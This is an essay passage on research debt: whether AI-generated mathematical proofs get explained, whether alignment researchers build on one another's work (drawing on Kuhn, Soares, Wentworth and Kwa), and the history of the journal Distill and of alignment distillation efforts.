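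The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The number of pairs implies that Ding used only one AI text per problem, so the study compares 11 AI texts with the human literature. Five of the problems had only one human paper each, which is not enough to estimate a standard deviation, and the study does not explain what it used in those cases. Two problems about fluids account for 35 of the 58 human papers. Ding selected papers that claim a result on the target without checking whether they were correct, so some are probably failed attempts.

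The main analysis also relied on structured summaries of the AI work, and summaries tend to emphasize results. When Ding used the complete AI texts, which was possible for five problems, the gap in explaining methods shrank to 0.53, with an interval from −2.06 to 1.20, and the gap in resolving the problem nearly disappeared, at 0.05. Both gaps were in the same direction as before, but five problems are too few to rule out chance. Vocabulary is also only a rough sign of explanation, since a text can contain all the words of a methods paper and still confuse the reader.

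Expert readers have reported something similar. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions for testing AI systems, and Daniel Litt estimated that the systems together solved six to eight of them. He found many of the correct solutions very poorly written, with the main ideas and obstacles often completely unclear, whereas human solutions usually let the reader identify them. This is one mathematician's judgement, and newer models have since overtaken the ones he assessed, but he was judging the explanations themselves rather than their vocabulary.

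### Verified proofs that nobody has understood

Litt's remarks appear in *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay by David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company. Bessis argues that a correct proof that nobody can understand adds nothing to the body of mathematics. Like Tao, he thinks that solving hard problems used to produce new ideas, so mathematicians could reward theorems and get concepts as well. AI systems can now prove theorems without supplying new concepts.

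His own career offers an example of how rewards affect explanation. He once announced a theorem at the bottom of the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He later realized that claiming the theorem had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up." Jaffe and Quinn had made the same complaint about Thurston.

Bessis thinks AI companies are now doing this on a larger scale. The startup Math Inc used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers had been working for years on the same formalization, which they hoped to add to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so that others could reuse its definitions and lemmas. Math Inc's version is 200,000 lines long and gives readers no intelligible place to start. By finishing first, the company took the credit and left the volunteers little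 reason to do the slow remaining work. Bessis predicts that formal mathematics will split into an intelligible layer, such as Mathlib, and "Mathslop", a store of results that are certainly true but that no human has understood.

Kevin Buzzard had a grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, so he was in a similar position when a complete computer-checked proof appeared in September 2026. In a passage that ajs1998 (2026) quoted on a discussion site, Buzzard wrote that the new proof went much further than he had promised his funders, but that he still had work to do. He had also promised contributions to Lean's library. His response is more hopeful than Bessis's account because it shows that a funder can pay for the remaining work even after the proof itself is finished. But few mathematicians have such a grant.

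The usual reply to Bessis is that AI systems able to find these proofs will also be able to explain them, to the extent that people can understand the explanations. On this view, Mathslop is a temporary backlog. Incentives support this reply, because authors have less reason to skimp on an explanation if a machine can write it with little effort on their part. A machine could also write separate versions for different readers, such as the topologists and analysts who needed very different explanations of Thurston's proof.

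Bessis grants that artificial systems will probably surpass people at this work some day, but he denies that this will follow straightforwardly from current progress. In early 2026, he rated the best models' ability to turn a formal proof into library mathematics at barely above zero. One reason to take the worry seriously is that developers can train a system to find proofs by checking its attempts with Lean, but no program can mark an explanation so reliably, although human judges can. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research* that First Proof assesses exposition separately from correctness, which at least gives developers a reason to care about exposition.

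The reply also does not persuade some readers because they value a different kind of understanding. Weinreich argues that mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it, so people who only read machine-written explanations will understand less, however good those explanations are. He may be right about authors, but most mathematicians already depend on many theorems that they neither proved nor wrote up, and a clear explanation saves them the same amount of time whether a person or a machine wrote it.

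Not every result needs an explanation. Bessis himself thinks it would be rational to spend ten billion dollars on computation for the equations for containing plasma if that brought fusion power sooner, even if understanding came a century later. An unreadable proof is worth far less when people want the result only to understand mathematics better.

### Digesting the Jacobian counterexample

A test of the reply came in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, with each entry given by a polynomial in the inputs. The Jacobian of a map measures how it stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero constant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has Jacobian 1, and subtracting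 *x*² from the second number undoes it.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). On 20 July he announced a counterexample in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it the same day in the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). The check is simple in principle. One calculates the Jacobian, confirms that it is constant, and shows that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse.

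Almost no verification debt remained after a day, but the calculation doesn't explain why such polynomials exist or how to find others. Terence Tao took up that question in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a post of about 2,400 words on his blog What's new, dated 21 July by the feed aggregator TagTeam. He begins by restating the condition on the Jacobian geometrically, as the condition that the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture was that the map can then be undone everywhere. Readers waited forty years for the book explaining Freedman's proof, although that proof was far harder to explain than three polynomials.

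Weinreich objects that Tao did not really digest the result himself, because Tao discloses that the post reports thoughts he got from an AI while writing it. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The comparison is unfair to Tao, who unlike the novice can judge what he passes on. An expert who asks the right questions, rejects bad answers and arranges the good ones does much of what a distiller does. If Weinreich's description is accurate, though, the case supports the claim that AI can help explain AI results much more strongly than it supports the hope that explaining will remain work for humans.

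Other mathematicians could evidently use the counterexample, because tens of sequel papers appeared within a week. Many were written with the help of AI, and they also gave everyone more to read. Tao's next attempt went less smoothly, judging by its title, "A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample". He posted it on 6 August, and it concerns a conjecture about whether shifted copies of a signal can cancel each other out.

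People have simplified machine proofs before. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of logic that had been open since the 1930s. The proof was a chain of equations that were very hard to read, and two years later Bernd Dahn published a revised proof that people could follow. More recently, people and machines shared the work of repairing the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Axiom's agents found the flaw, and Lyons and Solomon helped turn the solution into a theorem with its own paper. In both cases the part that needed explaining was small enough for a few specialists to handle.

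Whether enough specialists will volunteer depends partly on credit. Tao has proposed giving the people who verify and digest a proof some of the prestige that goes to whoever finds it first. Weinreich doubts that checking large numbers of AI-generated papers will ever seem prestigious, and suggests that mathematicians own results jointly instead. Anyone who could show that they understood a result as well as an author would become a co-owner, even years after publication. Under this scheme, someone who wrote up Bessis's abandoned theorem could still have earned credit for it. The scheme would be slow, because explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can take a whole graduate course.

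## Whether alignment researchers build on one another's work

Alignment researchers often can't easily use each other's results, because they disagree about which problems matter and which concepts to use. A reader may have to translate a colleague's work into familiar terms before using any of it. Group theorists, by contrast, could use the list of finite simple groups for decades without understanding its proof, because they all agreed on what a group is. If most alignment researchers are divided by such disagreements, better writing may remove only part of the field's research debt.

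One researcher has compared alignment research with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A complexity theorist doesn't really need to know who wrote a new paper, because it usually proves one of a few familiar types of result. But a reader of the AI Alignment Forum often has to guess which school a post belongs to from the author's name and a few keywords.

### Science before a paradigm

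Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, which means that they have no shared concepts, methods or standard of success. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn uses "paradigm" for an achievement that attracts a lasting group of researchers away from competing approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks*, which taught that light consists of particles, was one such paradigm. Later researchers learn from a paradigm which questions to ask and what a good answer looks like.

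Before Newton, several schools disagreed about what light was. Some thought it was particles given off by objects, and others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye. Each school emphasized the phenomena its own theory explained best. Authors had no shared beliefs to take for granted, so each felt forced to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and their books often addressed rival schools as much as they described nature.

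According to Kuhn, most electrical experimenters of the early eighteenth century read each other's work, yet their theories had "no more than a family resemblance". The experimenters united only after Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Franklin's theory never quite explained why two negatively charged objects repel each other, but it did better than its competitors. Electrical research then became more efficient, partly because researchers no longer had to keep restating the fundamentals.

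A paradigm therefore reduces both sides of interpretive labour. Suppose five researchers each have their own framework. To follow the others' work, each must learn four more, for a total of 20. If all five adopt one framework, each has at most one to learn, for a total of at most five. Real frameworks overlap, so the saving would be smaller, but it grows quickly with the number of frameworks.

Kuhn also doubted that translation can always succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* describes his controversial "incommensurability thesis", which holds that theories from different periods cannot be compared in certain deep ways. If the same is true of rival frameworks in alignment, even an excellent distiller will lose some of the meaning when translating between them. But Kuhn's thesis concerned theories from different periods, whereas alignment researchers are contemporaries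 and can ask their rivals what they mean.

Some people in the field think Kuhn's account doesn't fit alignment well. One critic points out that it mostly describes sciences that aim at discovery, such as physics, whose members can disagree completely about what progress means. Alignment researchers want to produce an advanced AI that is good for humanity, so they may agree on the goal and be confused only about how to reach it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, gives a reason to doubt this agreement. It argues that many AI safety researchers would probably define their field as research aimed at reducing harms from AI, but that people often treat some of this research as marginal or as not AI safety at all. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has also expanded to include milder harms and new kinds of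 harm. Both papers are about the wider field, and alignment researchers may agree more among themselves.

### Soares on stacking

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organization, argued that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that their efforts don't add up so that four times as many highly skilled people finish the work in about a quarter of the time. Soares had noticed that when somebody arrives with the vision to lead research, they start in a new direction and don't speed up anyone else's work.

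Soares gave five researchers as examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop ways of training AI systems with human feedback, gained nothing from each other's programmes. Adding John Wentworth didn't really speed up either of them, and adding Adam Shimi didn't speed up the other three. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, didn't overlap with any of the four. Soares allowed for partial exceptions, since Kosoy had found a collaborator who posts as Diffractor, and he thought that good support might double a leading researcher's speed. He had also tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, but none had worked.

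Soares thought the range of possible approaches was so broad, and people with a promising intuition so rare, that each new person would probably take a new direction. He didn't think anyone was making a mistake, but he worried about how long the work would take. In a model he called crappy, every approach succeeds after 30 years of study, so adding researchers doesn't bring the solution closer. In an earlier model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four parts that take 25 years each, however many people are available.

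One commenter replaced the fixed 30 years with a random wait that averages 30 years, with success equally likely in any year. With *n* independent approaches, the expected wait for the first success is then 30/*n* years. Four researchers who ignore one another would wait 7.5 years on average, the same as if their work stacked perfectly. Another commenter pointed out that each approach may still need a minimum amount of time. This minimum might be 10 years, for example, followed by a random wait that averages 20.

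| Time each approach needs | 1 researcher | 4 researchers | 20 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random, averaging 30 years | 30 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 years, then a random wait averaging 20 | 30 | 15 | 11 |

The third row seems the most realistic. Extra researchers shorten the wait a lot at first, but they can't bring it below 10 years. All three rows are based on the assumptions that every approach eventually works and that everyone recognizes the solution. Many approaches probably won't work. If one does, people with other frameworks will have to understand it before they can trust it, so researchers who work separately still need good explanations.

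Soares's definition of stacking is also very demanding. Fred Brooks, whose book Olah and Carter cite, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, and several commenters made similar points about large projects. The five examples therefore show that alignment falls short of an ideal, but not that it does worse than other fields. Another commenter objected that Einstein and Grothendieck, whom Soares mentioned as visionaries, both benefited greatly from working with other mathematicians.

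### Three possible causes

Researchers may fail to build on each other's work because the problem leads them to different approaches, because they explain their work badly, or because they prefer to invent their own methods. If poor explanation were the main cause, researchers who worked to understand a colleague's work would usually start using it.

Soares's own experience is a counterexample. He studied Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that very different minds tend to form the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. He liked Wentworth's intuitions and ambition to solve the whole problem, but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely. A clearer account might have saved him time, but it probably wouldn't have made him a collaborator. Someone replying to the stacking claim argued more generally that a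 direction may be unproductive if a researcher has pursued it for many years without persuading anyone.

Poor explanation still does some harm, because people repeat work without knowing it. One forum user complained that searching rarely turns up earlier versions of an idea, since authors use completely different terms for essentially the same idea. Another commenter wondered what an elementary textbook by all the major alignment researchers would contain. Trying to write one would test whether the field has a common core. Agreement on most of the chapters would mean that it does, and that much of the field's trouble comes from never having written that core down. Distillers would have little to work with if the researchers couldn't agree on the first chapter.

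A third commenter mainly blamed the problem, but also the culture of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The commenter thought people there could have understood agents and predictive systems several years sooner if they had built on the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist with an influential theory of the brain as a predicting machine. Instead they reinvented such ideas, which is more fun and earns more karma (points readers award to posts). The commenter argued that academic reviewers would not let authors ignore earlier work. This overestimates reviewers, who can only object to omissions they notice.

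Interpretability offers a better-documented case of reinvention. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from a neural network's internal numbers, how it computes its answers. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) describes the field's history. Researchers had trouble with artificial neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists had observed the same in brains, perhaps as early as 1998, and called it mixed selectivity. From 2022, interpretability researchers tackled the problem with sparse dictionary learning, which describes a network's activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Neuroscientists had used the same method in 1996. But when a commenter asked about the practical lesson, Sharkey replied that knowing more neuroscience might have saved his field some time, but not a huge amount. This is a guess,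 as is the estimate of "several years" for Friston, but Sharkey was judging the history of a field he works in.

So the problem itself is probably the main cause, and the other two make matters worse. Distillation can prevent accidental reinvention, but it can't create agreement between people who understand each other but expect different approaches to work.

### Research that does seem to stack

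The reply that suggested some directions are unproductive also named mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight as areas where researchers work in parallel. Several groups were working on each, and both had grown substantially. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. Researchers in this area have had a common starting point for years. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that scalable oversight was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out a technical agenda for the field.

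An area of research can grow even if each group pursues an unrelated idea, so the response to a flaw in sparse dictionary learning is better evidence that researchers build on one another's work. The method underestimates how strongly the items it finds are active, a flaw called shrinkage. Sharkey's history cites four papers from 2024 that tried to solve this and similar problems. Researchers recognized a fault in a shared method and tried to repair it, which Kuhn called normal science.

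Soares could answer that he wasn't talking about such work, since he set aside incremental research that is unlikely to change the overall situation. This answer risks making his claim true by definition, because if research counts as important only when it opens a new direction, important research never stacks.

Wentworth argued in late 2024, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, that the alignment research that builds on earlier work avoids the hardest problems. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and changes subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. In Wentworth's account,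 the field fills up over time with people like Bob, whom he compares to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

The story explains how a field could end up working on easy problems, but it isn't evidence that alignment did. Wentworth says he largely takes this as given, and he allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Alice has also learned something useful about why her problem is hard, and unless she writes it down, the next person will spend months learning the same thing. Wentworth doesn't dwell on this loss.

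Another sign that researchers build on one another's work is that they check each other's claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 27.8%. A new paper can also seldom cite a replication of its own result, because nobody has had time to carry one out. Finding out whether researchers check each other's work would require looking at what they published afterwards.

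### Whether explanations or results create a paradigm

In 2021, three years before he gave up hope of a good paradigm, Wentworth wrote a guide for newcomers called *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He quoted Kuhn's description of optics before Newton and said it very much applied to alignment. Because the field has no shared "frames", or ways of looking at the problem, he told readers to expect to spend a lot of effort explaining their own. He thought this would spread ideas and eventually create a paradigm. It would also help the researchers, who could hardly get funding or useful comments if nobody understood their goals. They would also have to read a lot, partly to learn which strategies had already failed.

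Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, called this misguided. He argued that a researcher establishes a paradigm by doing work that people generally recognize as impressive, which shows that at least part of the researcher's frame is correct. In his view, paradigms don't come from spreading ideas until everybody settles on a weighted average of them. He therefore thought researchers should talk to others mainly to learn which problems those people consider important, and then solve the problems in their own way. He suggested looking for problems that matter to several very different groups, such as those around Soares, Christiano, Dan Hendrycks, Jan Leike and David Bau.

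Franklin's success supports Kwa's view. Electricians came to accept his theory because it explained the Leyden jar, and publicizing his concepts would hardly have worked as well. But anyone could get a shock from the jar, so people from every school could see that it needed explaining. Alignment researchers have no equally obvious test. They disagree about which results on today's models would still hold for much more capable ones, so an experiment that impresses one group may seem irrelevant to another.

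A reply to Kwa similarly argued that even an impressive result needs some interpretation, especially if it comes from a frame that most people find alien. It added that paradigms sometimes combine several earlier frames, as when Newton drew on Kepler's laws and Galileo's work on force, and that this is possible only if people have explained those frames clearly. It also rejected the suggestion that Wentworth wanted people to explain instead of solving problems, since he was actively applying his own frames to concrete problems.

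If Wentworth is right, explaining a frame is worthwhile even before it has produced a major result, because other researchers may adopt it or combine it with their own. If Kwa is right, such explanations will change few minds, and distillers would do better to write short, accurate statements of the problems each group considers important and what it would accept as a solution. They could save their longest explanations for results that many groups care about. One could test these predictions by checking whether well-explained frames without major results gained users outside the group that invented them.

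In a published conversation, a member of the team that runs LessWrong said that archiving, tagging and distilling help ideas spread, but that researchers' efforts build on one another only if they also agree on what counts as progress. He hoped that better ways of reviewing research would bring such agreement. His colleague worried that people could learn to please the reviewers or follow the crowd, and that the field might then agree on something false. Distillers can help by explaining both an idea and how someone could find out that it is wrong.

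### Explaining work that may be thrown away

If alignment is pre-paradigmatic, much of its output may have no lasting value. One commenter considered it almost certain that researchers will eventually discard more than 80% of it, and called 80% arguably a best case for such a field. The commenter concluded that engaging with this work is "a deeply unattractive prospect". Distillers might conclude that most of it isn't worth distilling. Kuhn's history gives this view some support, since a profession that adopts a paradigm ignores the work of those who cling to older views.

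The 80% figure is a guess that isn't based on any count of abandoned ideas. Even if it is correct, it supports explaining less rather than skipping explanation altogether. In the earlier illustration, a 20% chance that an idea would matter still justified 45 hours of writing.

Researchers can also reject a theory and keep much of the work behind it. Kuhn writes that every school of optics before Newton contributed concepts, phenomena or techniques that Newton used. But early writers on electricity left out details that later proved important. Almost none mentioned that bits of chaff jump to a rubbed glass rod and then bounce off, because they thought the bounce was mechanical when it was in fact electrical repulsion. People who don't yet know which details matter should therefore be careful about leaving them out. In alignment, a plain record of what somebody tried and what happened may stay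 useful longer than a polished account of the theory that prompted the attempt.

The best reason to explain doubtful work is to help researchers learn what to discard. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." Others can find the mistake in a clearly stated idea, but a vague one can attract newcomers for years. For example, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote a detailed explanation and critique of the natural abstractions programme, which Soares thought was better overall than his own review. After an afternoon's reading, readers can leave the subject if they find the objections convincing, or continue with it knowing which objections they have to answer.

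This argument doesn't justify explaining everything thoroughly. An idea must be explained clearly enough for critics to test it, but if it fails, a short note on why is usually enough.

### Whether parts of alignment now have a paradigm

Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability was never pre-paradigmatic, because it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of thought using networks of simple units. Its researchers adopted the idea that networks represent things, often across many neurons, along with methods such as finding what makes a neuron respond most strongly or disabling a part to see what changes. The fields even have similar standards for a worthwhile result. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron in the human brain that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021, interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that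 responded to Donald Trump.

Sharkey divides the research into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that neural networks contain structure people can interpret. Neurons that responded to unrelated things then caused a crisis, which sparse dictionary learning largely resolved after 2022. By 2025 he saw a new crisis, because researchers had no satisfactory definition of the "features" their methods were supposed to find, and the methods gave mixed results on practical tasks.

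A missing definition is a serious form of research debt, because two papers can use the word "feature" for different things without their readers noticing. A shared vocabulary may therefore hide disagreements that rival schools with different vocabularies would notice.

Sharkey acknowledges that his conclusion is subjective, and that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. A commenter, TsviBT, objected that people use "pre-paradigmatic" to mean that a field has no satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, and proposed "pre-good-relevant-paradigm" instead. The new term is clumsy but more precise, and it removes most of the disagreement, since Sharkey doesn't claim that the inherited paradigm is a good one.

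*Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*, a post from July 2024, had already rated paradigms in the field on three tests derived from Kuhn: whether they have good evidence behind them, apply to many cases, and give later researchers something to build on. A mathematical description of transformers, the networks behind most language models, scored between 4.5 and 5 out of 5 on each test. The post still judged it too low-level, like a complete account of an organism's chemistry that doesn't reveal whether it has goals. The hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in a mathematical space scored only 2 for generality and 2 for usefulness to later work. These are one person's quick ratings, but they show how researchers can share a rigorous language and still be unable to answer the questions they care about most.

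Interpretability researchers also disagree about what counts as success. "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" proposes measuring progress by empirical feedback on problems relevant to safety. "The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap" objects that researchers will then keep methods because they beat simpler techniques that never look inside the model, whether or not the methods help anyone understand it. Which standard the field adopts affects how much explanation it needs. If researchers judge a method by its measured usefulness, others can run it and compare scores without fully understanding it, but if the goal is understanding, a result that nobody can explain has failed.

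Outside interpretability, people mostly describe partial progress. A participant in one recent discussion credited Christiano, Olah and a few others with creating a "half-paradigm" of machine-learning safety, which had won over many effective altruists but hadn't yet produced results impressive enough to take over completely. By Kwa's standard, it still needs such results. Another writer proposed testing whether alignment is paradigmatic by training AI systems on its research and seeing whether they become good alignment researchers. Failure could mean that the models are too weak or that the research is poor training material, and the writer suspected both. Success would be ambiguous too, because a capable enough model might do well despite a confused literature.

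## Attempts to pay the debt, from the journal Distill to alignment's distillation projects

Two groups have tried to reduce research debt. Olah, Carter and their colleagues ran Distill, a journal for clear explanations of machine learning, until 2021, and in 2022 alignment researchers began recruiting and training people to explain their field's results. Both attempts offer evidence about why the debt persists. Journals and prizes should help a lot if researchers explain too little because they get no credit for it. But if few people can explain difficult ideas well, more credit will mostly produce more weak explanations.

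### What Distill published and what it cost

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill* on 20 March, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and others. Its articles were web pages, so they could include interactive diagrams. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Distill*, mentions early articles on a neural network that generates handwriting and on t-SNE, a method for drawing data with many dimensions as a flat map. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) uses the t-SNE article to illustrate what the journal added. A paper that applies t-SNE typically reports its settings and the resulting map, but doesn't explain the choice of method. Distill's article let readers change the settings and see how the map changed.

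Researchers got little credit for explaining, so Distill's founders hoped that a journal would make interactive explanations "real" publications that universities could count. They also supported a separate prize that paid $10,000 for outstanding explanations published anywhere. According to Longterm Wiki's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, the prize started with $125,000, including $25,000 from Open Philanthropy and the rest from Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, so at least one funder already connected clear explanation with safety.

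Distill's guide for authors warned that an outstanding article often takes more than 100 hours. Sam Greydanus described the work in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), his Distill article about how AI systems learn to estimate the value of their actions. He reread a textbook, watched a course of lectures, and deleted his whole draft and started again a couple of times. He found the process frustrating but thought it made him a better researcher.

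Volunteer editors also spent 50 hours or more on some of the early articles. If such an article took its authors 100 hours and its editors 50, and 10,000 people read it, it would have to save each reader 54 seconds to make up for the time spent on it. The guide claims more readers than that for Distill's articles.

### Why the editors stopped

Distill went on hiatus on 2 July 2021. The editorial team explained why in Distill (2021), which Olah drafted with three others. They no longer believed in the plan behind the journal, because liberal institutions seemed to take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored Distill's articles even though a journal had published them. The editors also concluded that the main obstacle was the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required, rather than the lack of a venue.

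Distill's editors also had conflicting duties, because they coached authors for weeks and then had to decide whether to reject their articles. Their advice often came too late, after the author had already settled the foundations of the article. If an editor contributed enough to deserve co-authorship, accepting the credit made the journal look corrupt, and critics already complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors. The team therefore turned down some of these articles despite thinking readers would benefit from them. Several volunteers burned out, and as they tired, reviews became slower and more like those of an ordinary journal.

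Distill's history is only partial evidence against Olah and Carter's original view that explaining is neglected because it isn't in a researcher's interest. The journal never changed what conservative institutions reward, so it couldn't show what would happen if they rewarded explanation. The editors' experience is better evidence that effort and skill are serious obstacles, since they were already enthusiastic and still couldn't keep going. It doesn't show that paid staff would have failed too. One forum user who discussed reviving the idea thought it would need at least two full-time editors with the same vision, because training others to that standard is a job in itself.

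People kept publishing in Distill's style after the journal went on hiatus. The editors recommended that authors publish on their own websites, kept Distill's template freely available, and allowed its existing "threads" (series of linked articles on one subject) to continue. In Distill's Circuits thread, Olah and others had examined individual neurons and connections in an image-recognition network. He and colleagues at Anthropic later started a similar website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they have published interpretability research since December 2021. They no longer need a journal's approval, and explaining is part of their job. But they mostly explain their own new results, so the format does little to clarify older work that other people explained badly.

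### Wentworth's call for distillers

In April 2022, nine months after Distill's editors had blamed the shortage of effort and skill, John Wentworth proposed dividing the labour in alignment. He wrote in *Call For Distillers* that many technical alignment researchers are bad to mediocre at writing up their ideas, and that even good writers spend a lot of time on it. He gave an example from his own work. After working out the rough mathematics showing that two ways of defining abstractions are equivalent, he took about two months to publish the result because explaining it decently was so much work. He didn't think the explanation was very good, and he still had no post that explained well why the result was interesting.

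Wentworth proposed two jobs. An independent distiller chooses published work, explains its motivation and the intuition behind its mathematical arguments, and finds new examples. He cited Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos, though Miles aims at a broader audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. Mark Xu had done this for Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. The adjunct saves the researcher time and can speed up the research by supplying good examples.

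Wentworth listed demanding skills. A distiller has to invent examples while reading or discussing mathematics, and draw or write clearly for a wider audience. They also have to supply nearly all of what the 2017 essay calls interpretive labour, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to make much effort to understand the other. An adjunct must also write quickly and often, without too much perfectionism, which is nearly the opposite of how Distill worked.

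### The student contest and the practicum

Nine days after Wentworth's post, an effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a distillation contest for students worldwide. The contest asked them to explain the most confusing part of a difficult piece of writing, preferably for readers a few levels less advanced than its original audience. After removing duplicates, the organizer counted 48 entries from 26 universities. Two judges scored each entry on criteria such as depth of understanding, clarity and originality.

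The group awarded 17 prizes. If the top two winners received the advertised $2,500 and $1,250, the prizes totalled $9,000, less than a single Distill Prize. The winning entry explained Wentworth's programme of "selection theorems", which concern what kinds of agents selection pressures tend to produce. The organizer estimated that running the contest, including advertising and judging, took everyone involved 130 to 150 hours in total. That is about three hours per entry, compared with 50 hours of editing for some Distill articles.

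The organizer mainly judged the contest by the people it attracted. Most of the Berkeley entrants were new to her group, and some later joined its reading groups or events. After consulting Wentworth, she reported that the winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. The contest was a cheap and fairly successful way to recruit people. It is less clear how much it reduced research debt. The organizer, who hadn't studied computer science, found the entries helpful, and a couple of other readers told her the same. But all five judges worked in alignment, so they could tell whether an explanation was accurate but were poorly placed to notice what would confuse a newcomer.

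The Distillation for Alignment Practicum tried to teach distillation instead. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (August 2022) describes a six-week course for groups of three or four people, each with a facilitator. In the first two weeks, participants would form a hypothesis about what makes a distillation useful and which techniques achieve it. They would spend the next three weeks studying a piece of research and writing about it, and the last week revising their hypothesis based on how it went. The organizers admitted they weren't sure what makes a distillation great. They planned a trial run of three to five groups, or at most 20 participants. One applicant thought the opening was too theoretical, and suggested that participants write something short in the first week, get comments and improve it.

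The organizers don't seem to have published any results from the trial. Even a successful trial would have provided little evidence of reduced research debt unless readers, as well as the participants, had judged the finished explanations.

### One theorem, explained twice

Encouraged by the response to his call, Wentworth tried dividing the labour on a small result of his own. On 25 April 2022 he posted the mathematical argument without examples or motivation, under the title *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*, hoping that somebody else would explain it. When asked how long a proper explanation would have taken him, he said about one full day. Another user offered $500 for a good one.

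Thomas Kwa took up the request in *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto Efficient*. He begins with a skilled poker player who has never studied probability. She is Pareto-efficient, meaning here that she never chooses a strategy if another would do better in every possible situation, or "world". By a standard result in economics, she acts as if she gave each world *X* a weight *P*(*X*), which behaves like a probability, and maximized the weighted sum of her winnings, at least if she can randomize.

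Now suppose she plans what to do if her opponent raises. Her plan for that case changes her winnings only in worlds where the opponent does raise, so she can ignore the rest of the sum. If *o* is the observation that he raises, *a* is her action and *u* is her winnings, the part that remains is

Σ *P*(*X*) *u*(*a*, *X*) = *P*(*o*) × E[*u*(*a*, *X*) | *o*],

where the sum covers only the worlds in which she would observe *o*. The last factor is her expected winnings given that he raises. Since *P*(*o*) is the same whatever she does, the action that maximizes the whole expression also maximizes this conditional expectation.

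Suppose the opponent raises as a bluff in 30% of worlds and with a strong hand in 10%, and that calling wins $10 against a bluff and loses $10 against a strong hand. Calling then contributes 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $2 to the overall sum. Given a raise, the chance of a bluff is 75%, so calling is worth $5 on average. The $2 is this $5 multiplied by 0.4, the probability of a raise. The value of every other option is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change and the player behaves as if she were updating on evidence.

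Kwa understood the algebra in two or three hours, but writing the explanation took him about three days, plus roughly two hours of Wentworth's time for drafts and conversations. Much of the difficulty lay in the theorem's purpose. One reader still didn't see why the theorem needed several decisions, even after asking Wentworth, who conceded that his first explanation "wasn't very good" and tried again in the comments.

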